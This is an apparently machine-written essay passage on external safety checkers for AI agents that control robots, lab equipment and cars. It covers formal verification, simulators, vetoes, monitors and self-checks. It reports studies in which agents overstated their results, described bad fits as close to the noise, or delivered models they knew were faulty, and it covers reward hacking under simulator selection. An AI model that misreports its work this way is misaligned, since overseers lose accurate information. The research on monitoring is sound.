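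The arrangement requires a backup that is always available and brings the system to a safe state. Braking works for a slow robot on a flat floor, but a drone cannot just switch off its motors. The backup also depends on the same assumptions as the proof, so on the wet floor it would take over at 0.40 m and still hit the wall.

The monitor can protect against this by comparing the model's predictions with what the sensors measure. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025), Nora Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the team represented with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody had proved how large the model's errors could be. Ammann suggests that a monitor could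 detect when the real ball departs from the model's predictions and switch to a backup.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of checking to the most powerful AI systems. An AI system's output would take effect only after passing a check with three parts. A world model describes the output's consequences, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

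"World model" has a broader meaning here than in the section on learned world models. It can be a set of written equations, and Ammann wants people to be able to read and correct it.

The argument for the proposal starts from the limits of testing, since developers cannot test an AI system on every possible input. A very capable system might find an input that nobody tried. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a related argument, and one of its examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make dangerous sequences.

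### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His best example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the landing fail. Their proofs did not cover the physical landing itself, and a faulty transistor could still have ended the mission. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

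Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be vague and still be right. A proof that relies only on a temperature being below 50 degrees holds for any real temperature in that range. Likewise, the robot model with braking of at least 0.5 m/s² is correct on all three floors. This is a good answer if someone knows a safe range, but the range comes from measurement and judgement, and a proof cannot establish that no floor will ever be more slippery.

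Dickson also objects that the most serious dangers are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the necessary data. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, we would have to simulate a human body for years. The most advanced cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Ammann replies that it may be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, and nobody has to simulate the rest of the body. She admits that this check would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposes a simpler check, in which a board of experts approves a list of safe sequences and the machine makes nothing else. The machine then enforces a fixed limit instead of having to predict biological effects, but it also rejects every harmless sequence not yet on the list.

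This objection is much weaker for most of the machines discussed here. The equations for a braking robot or a loaded bracket are well known, and Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, but not for chatbots. The approach suits a foaming protein solution less well than a bracket but better than a chatbot.

Dickson asks how we can know, even with a perfect proof, that a machine is the one the proof describes. This question applies to any machine, however simple. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and agrees that the hardware must be trustworthy too. Cryptography can show that nobody has swapped the controller's software, but not whether the brake pads have worn since they were measured, so the machine still needs inspections.

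There is also a dispute about what the proposal promises. Dickson reads it as a claim that proofs can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme, replied that the specification can contain probabilities, so a proof could show, for example, that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. The word "guaranteed" suggests Dickson's reading, but the proposal does allow weaker claims.

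Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, declined an offer to co-author the paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The braking example supports his first point, since all the remaining risk is in the assumption that the robot can always brake at 2 m/s². But the proof is still useful because it reduces the question of whether the robot is safe to whether that assumption holds, which an engineer can test in an afternoon.

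Monitoring a system for surprises is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can detect when they fail. He overlooked this when he later added, in reply to Ammann, that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds also bet up to $10,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked. If someone does, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. A lock is a good test because it is small, rigid and well understood, but attackers choose their own methods. Before the terms were settled, a reader asked what would count as picking. Hatfield-Dodds's opponent, who supports the approach, later put his own chance of winning below 10% because no relevant physical project had started.

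### A British programme changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. The original plan was to have AI systems control physical processes under mathematical guarantees, to build support for gates around powerful AI. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work towards such applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

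The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went towards tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, that will try to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

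ARIA says it changed the programme because of the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It had also expected that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available, so that a gate could be placed between it and its users, and it now considers that expectation wrong. None of this shows that verification failed on physical machines. Open availability matters less to a robot's owner, who can put a gate in front of the motors whether or not the model is public. But the change makes the programme unlikely to produce the demonstration its critics asked for, at least in the physical world.

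Formal verification has better precedents in software, where Ammann cites an American military programme whose verified code withstood long attacks by expert hackers, including attacks on a helicopter that carries people. The proofs covered the software, not the helicopter's flight. They also took so much labour that the method was hard to extend to larger systems, which ARIA hopes AI can change. Ammann expects that as proofs take less labour, most of what people must still take on trust will be the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to examine carefully.

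The earlier physical projects will run to their planned end, including one that is building mathematical models of medicine supply chains. Robots, medical devices and water systems remain possible later uses. For these, engineers would verify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

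## How the methods compare and how they are combined

A proof that an arm can always stop in time is a stronger guarantee than a successful simulation, but it covers only the rule that somebody wrote down. The other kinds of checker have their own strengths and gaps:

| | Fixed limits | Simulator | Learned world model | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | Numbers, rules and the equipment's current state | Shapes, masses, friction and loads | Recordings, including failures | A written model, an exact rule and bounds on anything uncertain |
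| Hazards it can find | Those with a rule | Collisions, tipping and overload, if its equations cover them | Spills and clutter, if they resemble the recordings | Any breach of the rule that the model allows |
| What approval means | The proposal breaks no listed rule | This run went well in the simulation | The predicted result looks acceptable | The rule holds in every case the model covers |
| Speed and cost | Usually a fraction of a second | Seconds to hours | Often under a second, after costly training | Often quick during operation, after much expert work |
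| Typical false accept | A hazard that nobody listed | A wrong input or a missing physical effect | A confident mistake in an unfamiliar situation | A machine that doesn't match the model |
| Typical false reject | A harmless exception to a rule | A plan that fails only under unlikely conditions | A safe action unlike the recordings | A safe action that fails only in the assumed worst case |

The speeds vary a lot within each column. For example, RABIT's path simulation took about 2 seconds, while each stent simulation took two hours.

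When there are many fixed rules, a system must first decide which ones apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a learned model that chooses from 93 safety rules for each robot task. The model chose better than a search for rules with similar wording, but it still missed applicable rules in new scenes.

### A flask of hot solvent

Suppose a robot arm carries an open, straight-sided flask of hot solvent past a person at 0.5 m/s. The flask is 80 mm across, and the liquid is 10 mm below the rim.

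A fixed speed limit of 0.5 m/s would let the arm proceed. A more useful rule would require a vented lid on any container of hot solvent before the arm moves it. The checker can enforce this rule without predicting anything, and the lid also holds back some of the flammable vapour. But if nobody has written the rule, the checker will let the arm move the open flask.

A rigid-body simulator could show that the arm's elbow will hit a clamp stand, but it also needs equations for the liquid to predict a spill. When the arm brakes, the liquid at the front of the flask rises by half the flask's width times the braking rate, divided by the acceleration of gravity. Braking at 5 m/s² gives 40 × 5 ÷ 9.81 ≈ 20 mm, so solvent spills over the rim. At 1 m/s² the rise is about 4 mm, and the solvent stays in even if sloshing doubles that.

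A learned world model could predict the spill without this formula if it was trained on recordings of spills from similar flasks. But clear solvent in clear glass shows up poorly on camera, so the model may not be able to detect how full the flask is.

Formal verification could prove that the arm always stops before the person reaches it. Suppose the person may walk towards the arm at up to 1.6 m/s, and the brakes act without delay:

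| Braking | Time to stop | Arm moves | Person moves | Gap needed | Solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 2.5 cm | 16 cm | 18.5 cm | Spills |
| 1 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm | 80 cm | 92.5 cm | Stays in |

A proof based on the harder braking would be valid, and the moving arm would never touch the person. The arm could still throw hot solvent at them, because the rule prohibits only contact. Gentler braking avoids both dangers, but the arm has to stop whenever someone comes within about a metre, which would happen constantly in a small laboratory.

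The checkers have to share some information, because the proof about the person must use the braking limit set by the spill calculation. A sensible order would be to check for the lid first, then simulate the path, and keep the verified stop active while the arm moves.

### Vetoes and weighted scores

Several checkers may disagree about the same plan. If the system simply adds their scores, a plan that one checker predicts will lead to an accident can still outscore a safer plan by making good progress. A veto prevents this by rejecting any plan that fails a check, whatever its other scores.

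*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) describes a system that keeps the two separate. It first vetoes any robot plan that breaks the required format, refers to objects that don't exist or uses positions the arm can't reach. If no plan passes, the system returns none, whereas Verify2Act carried out its best rejected plan.

Each surviving plan then receives several ratings between 0 and 1. Some are calculated, for example from the distance to a fragile object, and one comes from an AI model that judges whether the plan makes sense. The system effectively multiplies the ratings, giving some more weight than others. With equal weights, a plan rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.081, while one rated 0.6 three times scores 0.216. The second plan ranks higher despite its lower average because a very low rating is hard to make up for with high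 ones.

Ramesh and Huang tested this on 15 scenes with 12 plans for each. A program checked whether each plan would logically reach its goal without endangering fragile objects, but it did not simulate the arm's movement. They repeated the test with four models writing the plans:

| Model that wrote the plans | Safe successes with its first plan | With the full system | With the vetoes and one further check |
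|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 12 of 15 | 13 | 13 |
| InternVL3-38B | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Pixtral-12B | 12 | 11 | 13 |

The full system gained one scene with one model and lost one with another, so the robot test is little evidence that it helps. In some cases the system also had little to choose between, because Gemma wrote identical plans in 13 of the 15 scenes, and for two scenes none of Qwen's 12 plans was safe.

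The check in the last column tests whether each action's preconditions hold, for example whether a drawer is open before the robot puts something in it. It did at least as well as the full system with every model, but it had an advantage because its preconditions came from the same program that determined whether the plan succeeded. The vetoes alone were not enough, since a random choice among Qwen's surviving plans succeeded safely in only 11 scenes.

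The system helped much more on tasks without a robot. When one model wrote code for 25 tasks, the safety score of the chosen programs rose from 0.66 to 0.94. The gains were generally largest when the model's first answer was often bad. Adjusting the weights for each task made no measurable difference on any of the four kinds of task, because the answers that remained after the vetoes had very similar ratings.

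A rating that looks reasonable can favour the wrong plan. In an early robot simulation, Ramesh and Huang found that smoother movements were less safe because they gave the arm's controller less time to settle. Before adding such a rating, a designer should test whether high scores go with fewer accidents.

### A veto based on a wrong simulation

A veto removes only the dangers that the checker predicts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding errors to a simulator. A learned controller proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and the simulator chose the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. In some runs the simulator misplaced objects, typically by about 15 cm, and in others it made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

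The robot itself was also simulated, but without these errors. It attempted 60 tasks ten times with each version of the simulator:

| | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One movement proposed, so no choice | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, simulator with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The accurate simulator more than halved the violations, while the faulty ones barely reduced them. In some tasks, violations increased with the number of candidates. With a simulated arm that was too weak, for example, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40% to 80% of runs as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out such tasks because they show the effect clearly, so these results are not typical.

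They also applied a strict veto to a set of saved decisions from runs in which the simulator misplaced objects. The veto excluded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe movements selected still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. All of these movements looked safe in the simulation, just as the floating solar panels looked productive.

One partial remedy was to choose at random among the candidates, strongly favouring those with high scores. With the arm that was too weak, this reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs. The benefit was smaller when the simulator misplaced objects, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

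### One checker, then two

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are dangerous, and a checker blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and 4% of the safe ones. On average, it lets through 2.5 dangerous proposals (50 × 0.05) and blocks 38 safe ones (950 × 0.04).

Suppose a checker blocks 95% of dangerous proposals and 4% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, it blocks an average of 47.5 dangerous proposals and 38 good ones, so 44% of its refusals are mistakes. If only 5 are dangerous, it blocks 4.75 dangerous proposals and about 40 good ones, so 89% of its refusals are mistakes. As agents get better, a larger share of refusals will therefore be false alarms even if the checker hasn't changed, and people may start to override it, as the Therac-25's operators did.

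A second checker with the same error rates can help, depending on how the two are combined. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dangerous proposals. If they tend to miss the same proposals, both can miss as many as 5%, in which case the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

| | Dangerous proposals let through, of 50 | Good proposals blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
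| One checker | 2.5 | 38 |
| Two independent checkers, either can block | 0.125 | 74.5 |
| Two independent checkers, both must agree to block | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Two checkers with identical errors | 2.5 | 38 |

Real checkers usually fall in between. Suppose both rely on a camera that cannot see the hazard in 2% of dangerous cases, and their other errors are independent. Together they miss about 2.1% of dangerous cases, eight times the rate if all their errors were independent. A third checker using the same camera could not bring this below 2%, but one using a different sensor might.

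### AEGIS: cheap checks first

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) combines checks for the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid-handling robot common in university laboratories. Industrial machines costing $100,000 to $300,000 can detect a failed transfer from the pressure in the pipette. The OT-2 has no pressure sensor, so it continues even when the tip is empty.

Before the run, a language model reads the robot's script and checks it against 22 rules for particular experiments. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. Breaking this rule would ruin the result, but the script could still run without errors in the manufacturer's simulator.

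The team tested this with 24 scripts, 13 of which contained a planted fault. Two of the supposedly correct scripts, from Opentrons' own tutorials, turned out to reuse tips wrongly, so there were really 15 faulty scripts and 9 good ones:

| Checker | Faulty scripts caught, of 15 | Good scripts flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching with the rules | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o without the rules | 15 | 8 |
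| GPT-4o with the rules | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 without the rules | 15 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 with the rules | 15 | 1 |

(The number of good scripts flagged by pattern matching follows from its published overall score.)

Pattern matching missed faults that depended on how the code ran, such as a loop that reused a tip by default. The language models found these faults but raised too many false alarms without the rules, so each method made up for the other's weakness. Nemotron-3 Ultra, a free model, did as well as Claude Opus 4 when it had the rules. But each planted fault broke one of the 22 rules, so the test doesn't measure how many mistakes outside those rules the combination would catch.

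During the run, a webcam takes four pictures of the pipette tip for each well. A small model trained only on normal transfers measures how unusual the pictures look. If they resemble those from the first six wells, which the system assumes are normal, the system does nothing further. Otherwise it sends the pictures to Claude Opus 4.7, and only Claude can pause the robot.

Claude's assessment costs about $0.108 per well. Setty and colleagues expect the small model to refer about 15.7% of wells, so a plate with 96 wells would cost 96 × 0.157 × $0.108 ≈ $1.63. Sending every well to Claude would cost $10.33. They compared the two arrangements on a real robot, with five runs for each planted failure:

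| Failure | Small model first | Claude checks every well |
|---|---|---|
| Some liquid left in the tip, red dye | 3 of 5 caught | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Tip never filled, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip attached | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

The cheaper method therefore misses some failures, because wells that the small model passes are not checked again. Tips that were never filled are an exception, because the small model was more likely than Claude to notice that the tip was already empty on its way to the well. After the transfer, an unfilled tip looks just like one that has emptied properly, and Claude tended to assume that it had.

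Both arrangements failed with clear water in a clear tip. On recorded pictures, the small model had caught 8 of 12 failures with water, so the pictures contained some useful information. In the live system, though, the small model had to flag a failure as unusual and Claude then had to confirm it, like the pair of checkers that must both agree to block. Claude could rarely see the water, so spending more on the same check would hardly have helped. Setty and colleagues suggest photographing the finished plate from above to measure the liquid in the wells, which would work whether or not the tip is transparent.

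The small model couldn't safely pause the robot on its own either. In the test on recorded pictures, it caught 23 of 36 failures but flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. It was worst at air bubbles, catching only 1 of 6, so AEGIS might not have spotted the trouble in Genentech's protein assay.

The system is also slow. It takes about 9.5 seconds to issue a pause, and the robot stops about 13 seconds after the failure. If the script uses the same tip for several wells, the robot may contaminate the next well before it stops.

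Other quick checks can run before the first transfer. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes using a webcam to check whether each slot holds the right labware. The check took a median of 2.1 seconds. If it reports a mismatch, the operator decides what to do, because the check itself may be wrong.

### Validation layers in self-driving cars

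Self-driving cars use the same idea on a much larger scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system in each robotaxi that checks every path the learned driving model proposes. The system checks for possible collisions and violations of physical limits or traffic law, and it can override the model. Waymo calls this design "non-negotiable" for cars without a human driver.

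The checker is also an AI system, and it may miss some of the same things as the AI driver it checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that identifies objects, generates paths and produces signals for validating those paths. If that model fails to detect a cyclist, both the path and the check could be wrong. Waymo does not explain what other information the check uses, so outsiders can't tell how independent it is of the model.

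The chip company NVIDIA runs a learned driving model alongside a "classical safety stack" in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which still needs human supervision. For robotaxis, NVIDIA describes rule-based guardrails such as automatic emergency braking. Fixed rules are less likely than a second neural network to repeat the driving model's mistakes, but they can rely on the same faulty sensor data.

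Tesla relies more on a single network. In his 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its AI team, argues that separate rules cannot handle real roads. His example is a puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Rules against driving through the puddle and against entering the lane would leave the car stuck, and the right choice depends on the traffic and how far the car can see.

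This is a strong argument against building a whole driver from rules, but a weaker one against a validation layer. The layer can leave the choice between the puddle and the other lane to the learned driver, and block only a path that would lead to a collision. A rule against ever crossing the centre line would be a bad one, because it would also stop a car from passing a broken-down lorry. Elluswamy's talk concentrated on how the network drives, and he did not rule out a separate check in Tesla's cars.

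Wayve, a British company, also promotes a single learned driver. But Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers can't just add data and "hope that hallucinations go away". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but reports finding no details of how it works. The companies' systems may therefore differ less than their advertising suggests.

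They also have a commercial interest in the argument. A Waymo executive says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems, which go straight from sensor data to steering, could not meet the company's safety standard. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and Tesla says its system at least doubles the distance between collisions compared with manual driving. The companies count different crashes and use different baselines, and neither figure isolates the effect of a validation layer. To measure this effect, a company would have to publish how many proposed paths its layer blocked, how many of those would have led to a crash, and how many crashes followed a path the layer had approved.

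## Does an agent need a checker outside itself?

Waymo will not run a driverless car without a separate check, but it has not published how many crashes the check prevents. The evidence for AI agents in laboratories and workshops is also incomplete, so the argument for a checker outside the agent is worth taking apart. It has four premises:

1. Agents still propose bad actions often enough to matter.
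2. They do not reliably catch these mistakes themselves.
3. An outside checker catches many of the mistakes they miss.
4. The harm it prevents outweighs what it costs.

A checker is outside the agent if the agent can neither change it nor skip it. A simulator that the agent chooses to run is a checker, but it doesn't count as outside because the agent could skip it.

### Are bad proposals still common?

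The most recent evidence on engineering work is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 14 models on 26 long tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Three of the tasks are to rebuild parts from drawings or scans, one is to design concrete buildings, and one is to design an electric aircraft. The other 21 involve software, machine learning and scientific computing. The agent has between 4 and 18 hours to work on a task. A score of 0 means no improvement on the solution supplied at the start, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

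Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 54.6. A safe design can still score low, since a concrete frame that would stand up loses points for being expensive. Cole and colleagues also chose hard tasks. They rejected any task on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way to the top score, and accepted only 26 of the roughly 400 that had passed automatic screening. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail at ordinary engineering.

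Together with the gearboxes that didn't turn and the frames that could buckle, this is good evidence that agents still produce many inadequate designs. The evidence that they cause physical harm is much weaker, because there appears to be no public report of an injury from a language-model agent's plan.

### Eighteen points lower on hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* is most useful on whether agents can judge their own work. In most tasks, the agent has some example cases to test against, and the final score comes from other cases that it never sees. For 21 tasks, Cole and colleagues scored the finished work on both sets with the same formula. The average was 18 points lower on the hidden cases. These are the averages of all 14 models on the physical engineering tasks:

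| Task | Provided cases | Hidden cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | 27.9 | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| Parts from scans | 36.3 | 26.0 | 10.3 |
| Electric aircraft | 42.3 | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Free-form parts from drawings | 48.8 | 29.6 | 19.2 |
| Machined parts from drawings | 40.8 | 21.5 | 19.3 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points. In its best attempt at the machined parts, the model's program rebuilt two example parts perfectly, but on similar hidden parts it gave a flange an oversized outline and replaced a bracket's leaning upright with a short, straight block.

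Some of the difference is by design, because two tasks test whether a method works on new machines or in new regions. Without those two tasks, the average gap is 12 points.

Cole and colleagues then had each model read the log of each of its runs and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but only 55% did. The models made these forecasts after the run, so they may differ from what the agents believed when they submitted their work. But 89% of the logs contained an estimate made during the run, and those estimates were even further off, at 25 points too high. In about half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that the work would not hold up on new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were no better than the rest.

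The agents were much better at comparing their own attempts. Picking the attempt with the best score on the provided cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the highest hidden score. So an agent's own tests are a decent guide to which of two designs is better, but a poor guide to whether either is good enough, which is what a gate has to decide.

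### An aircraft and twelve test flights

The aircraft task resembles real design work because the agent cannot run the final test. It receives a brief, a working design to improve, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It can measure parts on a simulated bench, write its own model of the physics and run up to twelve test flights. A private simulator then flies the finished aircraft 34 times, on three missions, with different winds and small variations in how the aircraft is built and its mechanisms behave. Only one of the 112 attempts reached the top score.

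In a follow-up with Claude Opus 5.5, every run used all twelve test flights, and the agent usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left. In one log, the agent explained that more changes would be hard to validate with "no flight tests remaining". That is a sensible reason to stop changing the design, but it doesn't show that the design is ready.

Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The agent was pacing itself by the stated deadline, so its decision to stop is weak evidence that the aircraft was finished.

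### Telling agents to check more

If agents overrate their work because they don't check it enough, an instruction to check more should help. Cole and colleagues tested this with 192 finished solutions to two tasks, the concrete buildings and a software problem. They gave Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol one more hour each to improve their own earlier solutions. In half of the runs, they also told the agent to compare every change with the earlier solution on the provided cases, and to resubmit the earlier solution if nothing was better.

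The agents became more careful, resubmitting the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% without the instruction. But their hidden scores were 0.1 points lower on average, which is no real difference. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the solution worse, the score on the provided cases had stayed level or gone up, so checking against those cases again could not have revealed the damage.

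Self-checks can still be useful. Many of the agents' programs for rebuilding parts compare the finished solid with the drawing or scan, then correct the solid. When Cole and colleagues disabled this step in GPT-6.1 Sol's programs, scores fell by 26 points on the hidden parts and by 47 on the provided parts, so the check helped more on the examples that the agent had used to develop it.

The second premise therefore needs qualifying. Agents catch many of their own mistakes, and those that remain tend to involve situations that their tests don't cover. An outside checker with the same test cases would miss them too, so it needs information that the agent didn't use.

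### Agents that saw the misfit and delivered anyway

An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) treated agents like an engineering office hired by a client. The agents received a description of a device, measurements of its behaviour and the amount of random noise in those measurements. They had to build a working model in Modelica, a language that describes a machine as connected components such as springs, motors and masses.

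A correct model's predictions should differ from the measurements only by about the size of the noise. Frochte and Schmidt allowed an error of up to √2 (about 1.41) times the noise. The squares of independent errors add, so at this limit the model's own error is as large as the noise (√(1² + 1²) = √2).

Sixteen language models took part, and nine of them reached the required accuracy at least once. These nine made 138 runs on four simulated devices, and 85 runs passed. In 40 of the 53 failures, the model was already outside the limit on the very data the agent had fitted it to, typically by a wide margin (a median of 3.6 times the noise). A single division would have revealed this. The agents' reports show what happened:

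| What the report said about the fit | Runs |
|---|---|
| Named the excess error or a limitation of the model, and delivered it anyway | 23 |
| Described the fit as close to the noise, although the numbers said otherwise | 11 |
| Gave the numbers without judging them | 4 |
| Gave errors within the limit, which the evaluators' own simulation contradicted | 1 |
| No finished report | 1 |

One of the 11 reports concluded that its errors were "at or just above the noise floor", although the error it gave, 0.858 amperes, was 1.72 times the noise level of 0.5 amperes.

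The 23 reports in the top row are less serious than they look, because an engineer may reasonably deliver an imperfect model and say what is wrong with it, and the instructions had given the noise but not the acceptance limit. In a follow-up, Frochte and Schmidt stated the limit for three combinations of agent and task that had usually failed. The agents then passed in 13 of 24 runs, compared with none of nine when the limit was not stated. When they still missed the limit, their reports no longer described the fit as close to the noise. Writing down the limit takes almost no effort, and anyone who gives work to an agent should do it first. A gate is still useful for the other 11 runs, because reporting a fault helps only if someone reads the report and refuses the delivery.

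### A motor that creates energy

One model passed the accuracy test but violated conservation of energy. It described a battery-driven motor that took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy in twenty seconds and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

In a motor of this kind, the same constant k links voltage to speed and torque to current:

- voltage = k × speed
- torque = k × current

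Electrical power is voltage times current, and mechanical power is torque times speed. Both equal k × speed × current, so the coupling conserves energy. The agent had built the coupling from separate blocks and fitted the two constants independently, getting 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque. The modelled motor therefore delivered 1.158 ÷ 0.614 ≈ 1.89 times the power it received.

The curves still matched the measurements because the model's battery voltage, resistance and inductance were also too low by almost the same factor, which cancelled the error. Comparing power in with power out revealed the error immediately, which more measurements of the same kind could not have done.

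Frochte and Schmidt ran this comparison on 68 models that contained a motor, and only this one failed. It came from the smallest AI model in the study that could run on an office's own computers and still reach the required accuracy. The check is worth running even if it rarely finds a fault, because it takes one short simulation and needs no new data.

The power balance and the study of household robots are both good support for the third premise. In the household robot study, feedback from a logical checker improved results more than feedback from a second copy of the model. The six obvious faults blocked at Carnegie Mellon are weaker support. Most of this evidence comes from simulations and planted faults, so nobody yet knows what share of everyday mistakes an outside checker would catch.

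### Better models

The simplest argument against a separate checker is that agents will soon not need one. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, scored 29.1 on *OWE-Bench*, and Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 two months later. In the Modelica study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all four simulated tasks in every run.

Both results need some care. Fable 5.2 made much better designs than most other models, but its tests overstated their quality by about as much as the other models' tests did. Its work scored 14.5 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, which is close to the typical gap. Frochte and Schmidt also point out that three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, which would produce that result about 2.4% of the time (0.29³). Someone who wants to drop the checker because the agent has become reliable needs a long record of the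 agent's mistakes, and running the checker is a good way to collect one.

### Training planners to respect limits

Developers can also train the limits into the agent. Ji, Chen and colleagues did this in *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners* (2025) with two small language models that plan for several robot arms at once. The arms pass boxes to one another until each box is on its target. A plan fails if an arm has to reach too far, two arms collide or two boxes end up in the same place.

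The models first learned from worked examples. They then wrote their own plans, and a simulator scored each one. A plan earned 1 point if it finished the task without breaking any limit and 0 otherwise, with small adjustments for format and length. These are the success rates of the better of the two, Qwen3-4B, and of the best model without such training:

| | Flat grid | Three-dimensional simulator |
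|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini, no special training | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B after worked examples | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B after scored practice | 87% | 53% |

(Each figure is for the better of two ways of planning.)

The large improvement carried over to new layouts, with 79% success on the flat grid when the arms stood in random positions. These models are all old, and a larger one with the same training would probably do even better.

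But the training needed a checker, because the simulator determined which plans earned the point. It seems odd to use a checker for thousands of practice plans and then switch it off when the real arms start to move. Nearly half of the plans in the more realistic simulator still failed. Training also builds in the limits that applied at the time. If a technician later fits a longer gripper, a gate can use the new length the same day, whereas the trained planner can account for it only if somebody supplies it.

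### Self-checks in a chemistry laboratory

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is a good test of how well an agent can check its own work. It turns a chemist's request into instructions for a large liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of self-check. In the guided kind, the language model answers a separate question about each common error, such as whether the protocol uses the right set of vials. In the unguided kind, it looks for any mistake and revises the protocol until it finds nothing more to correct, up to a limit of five revisions.

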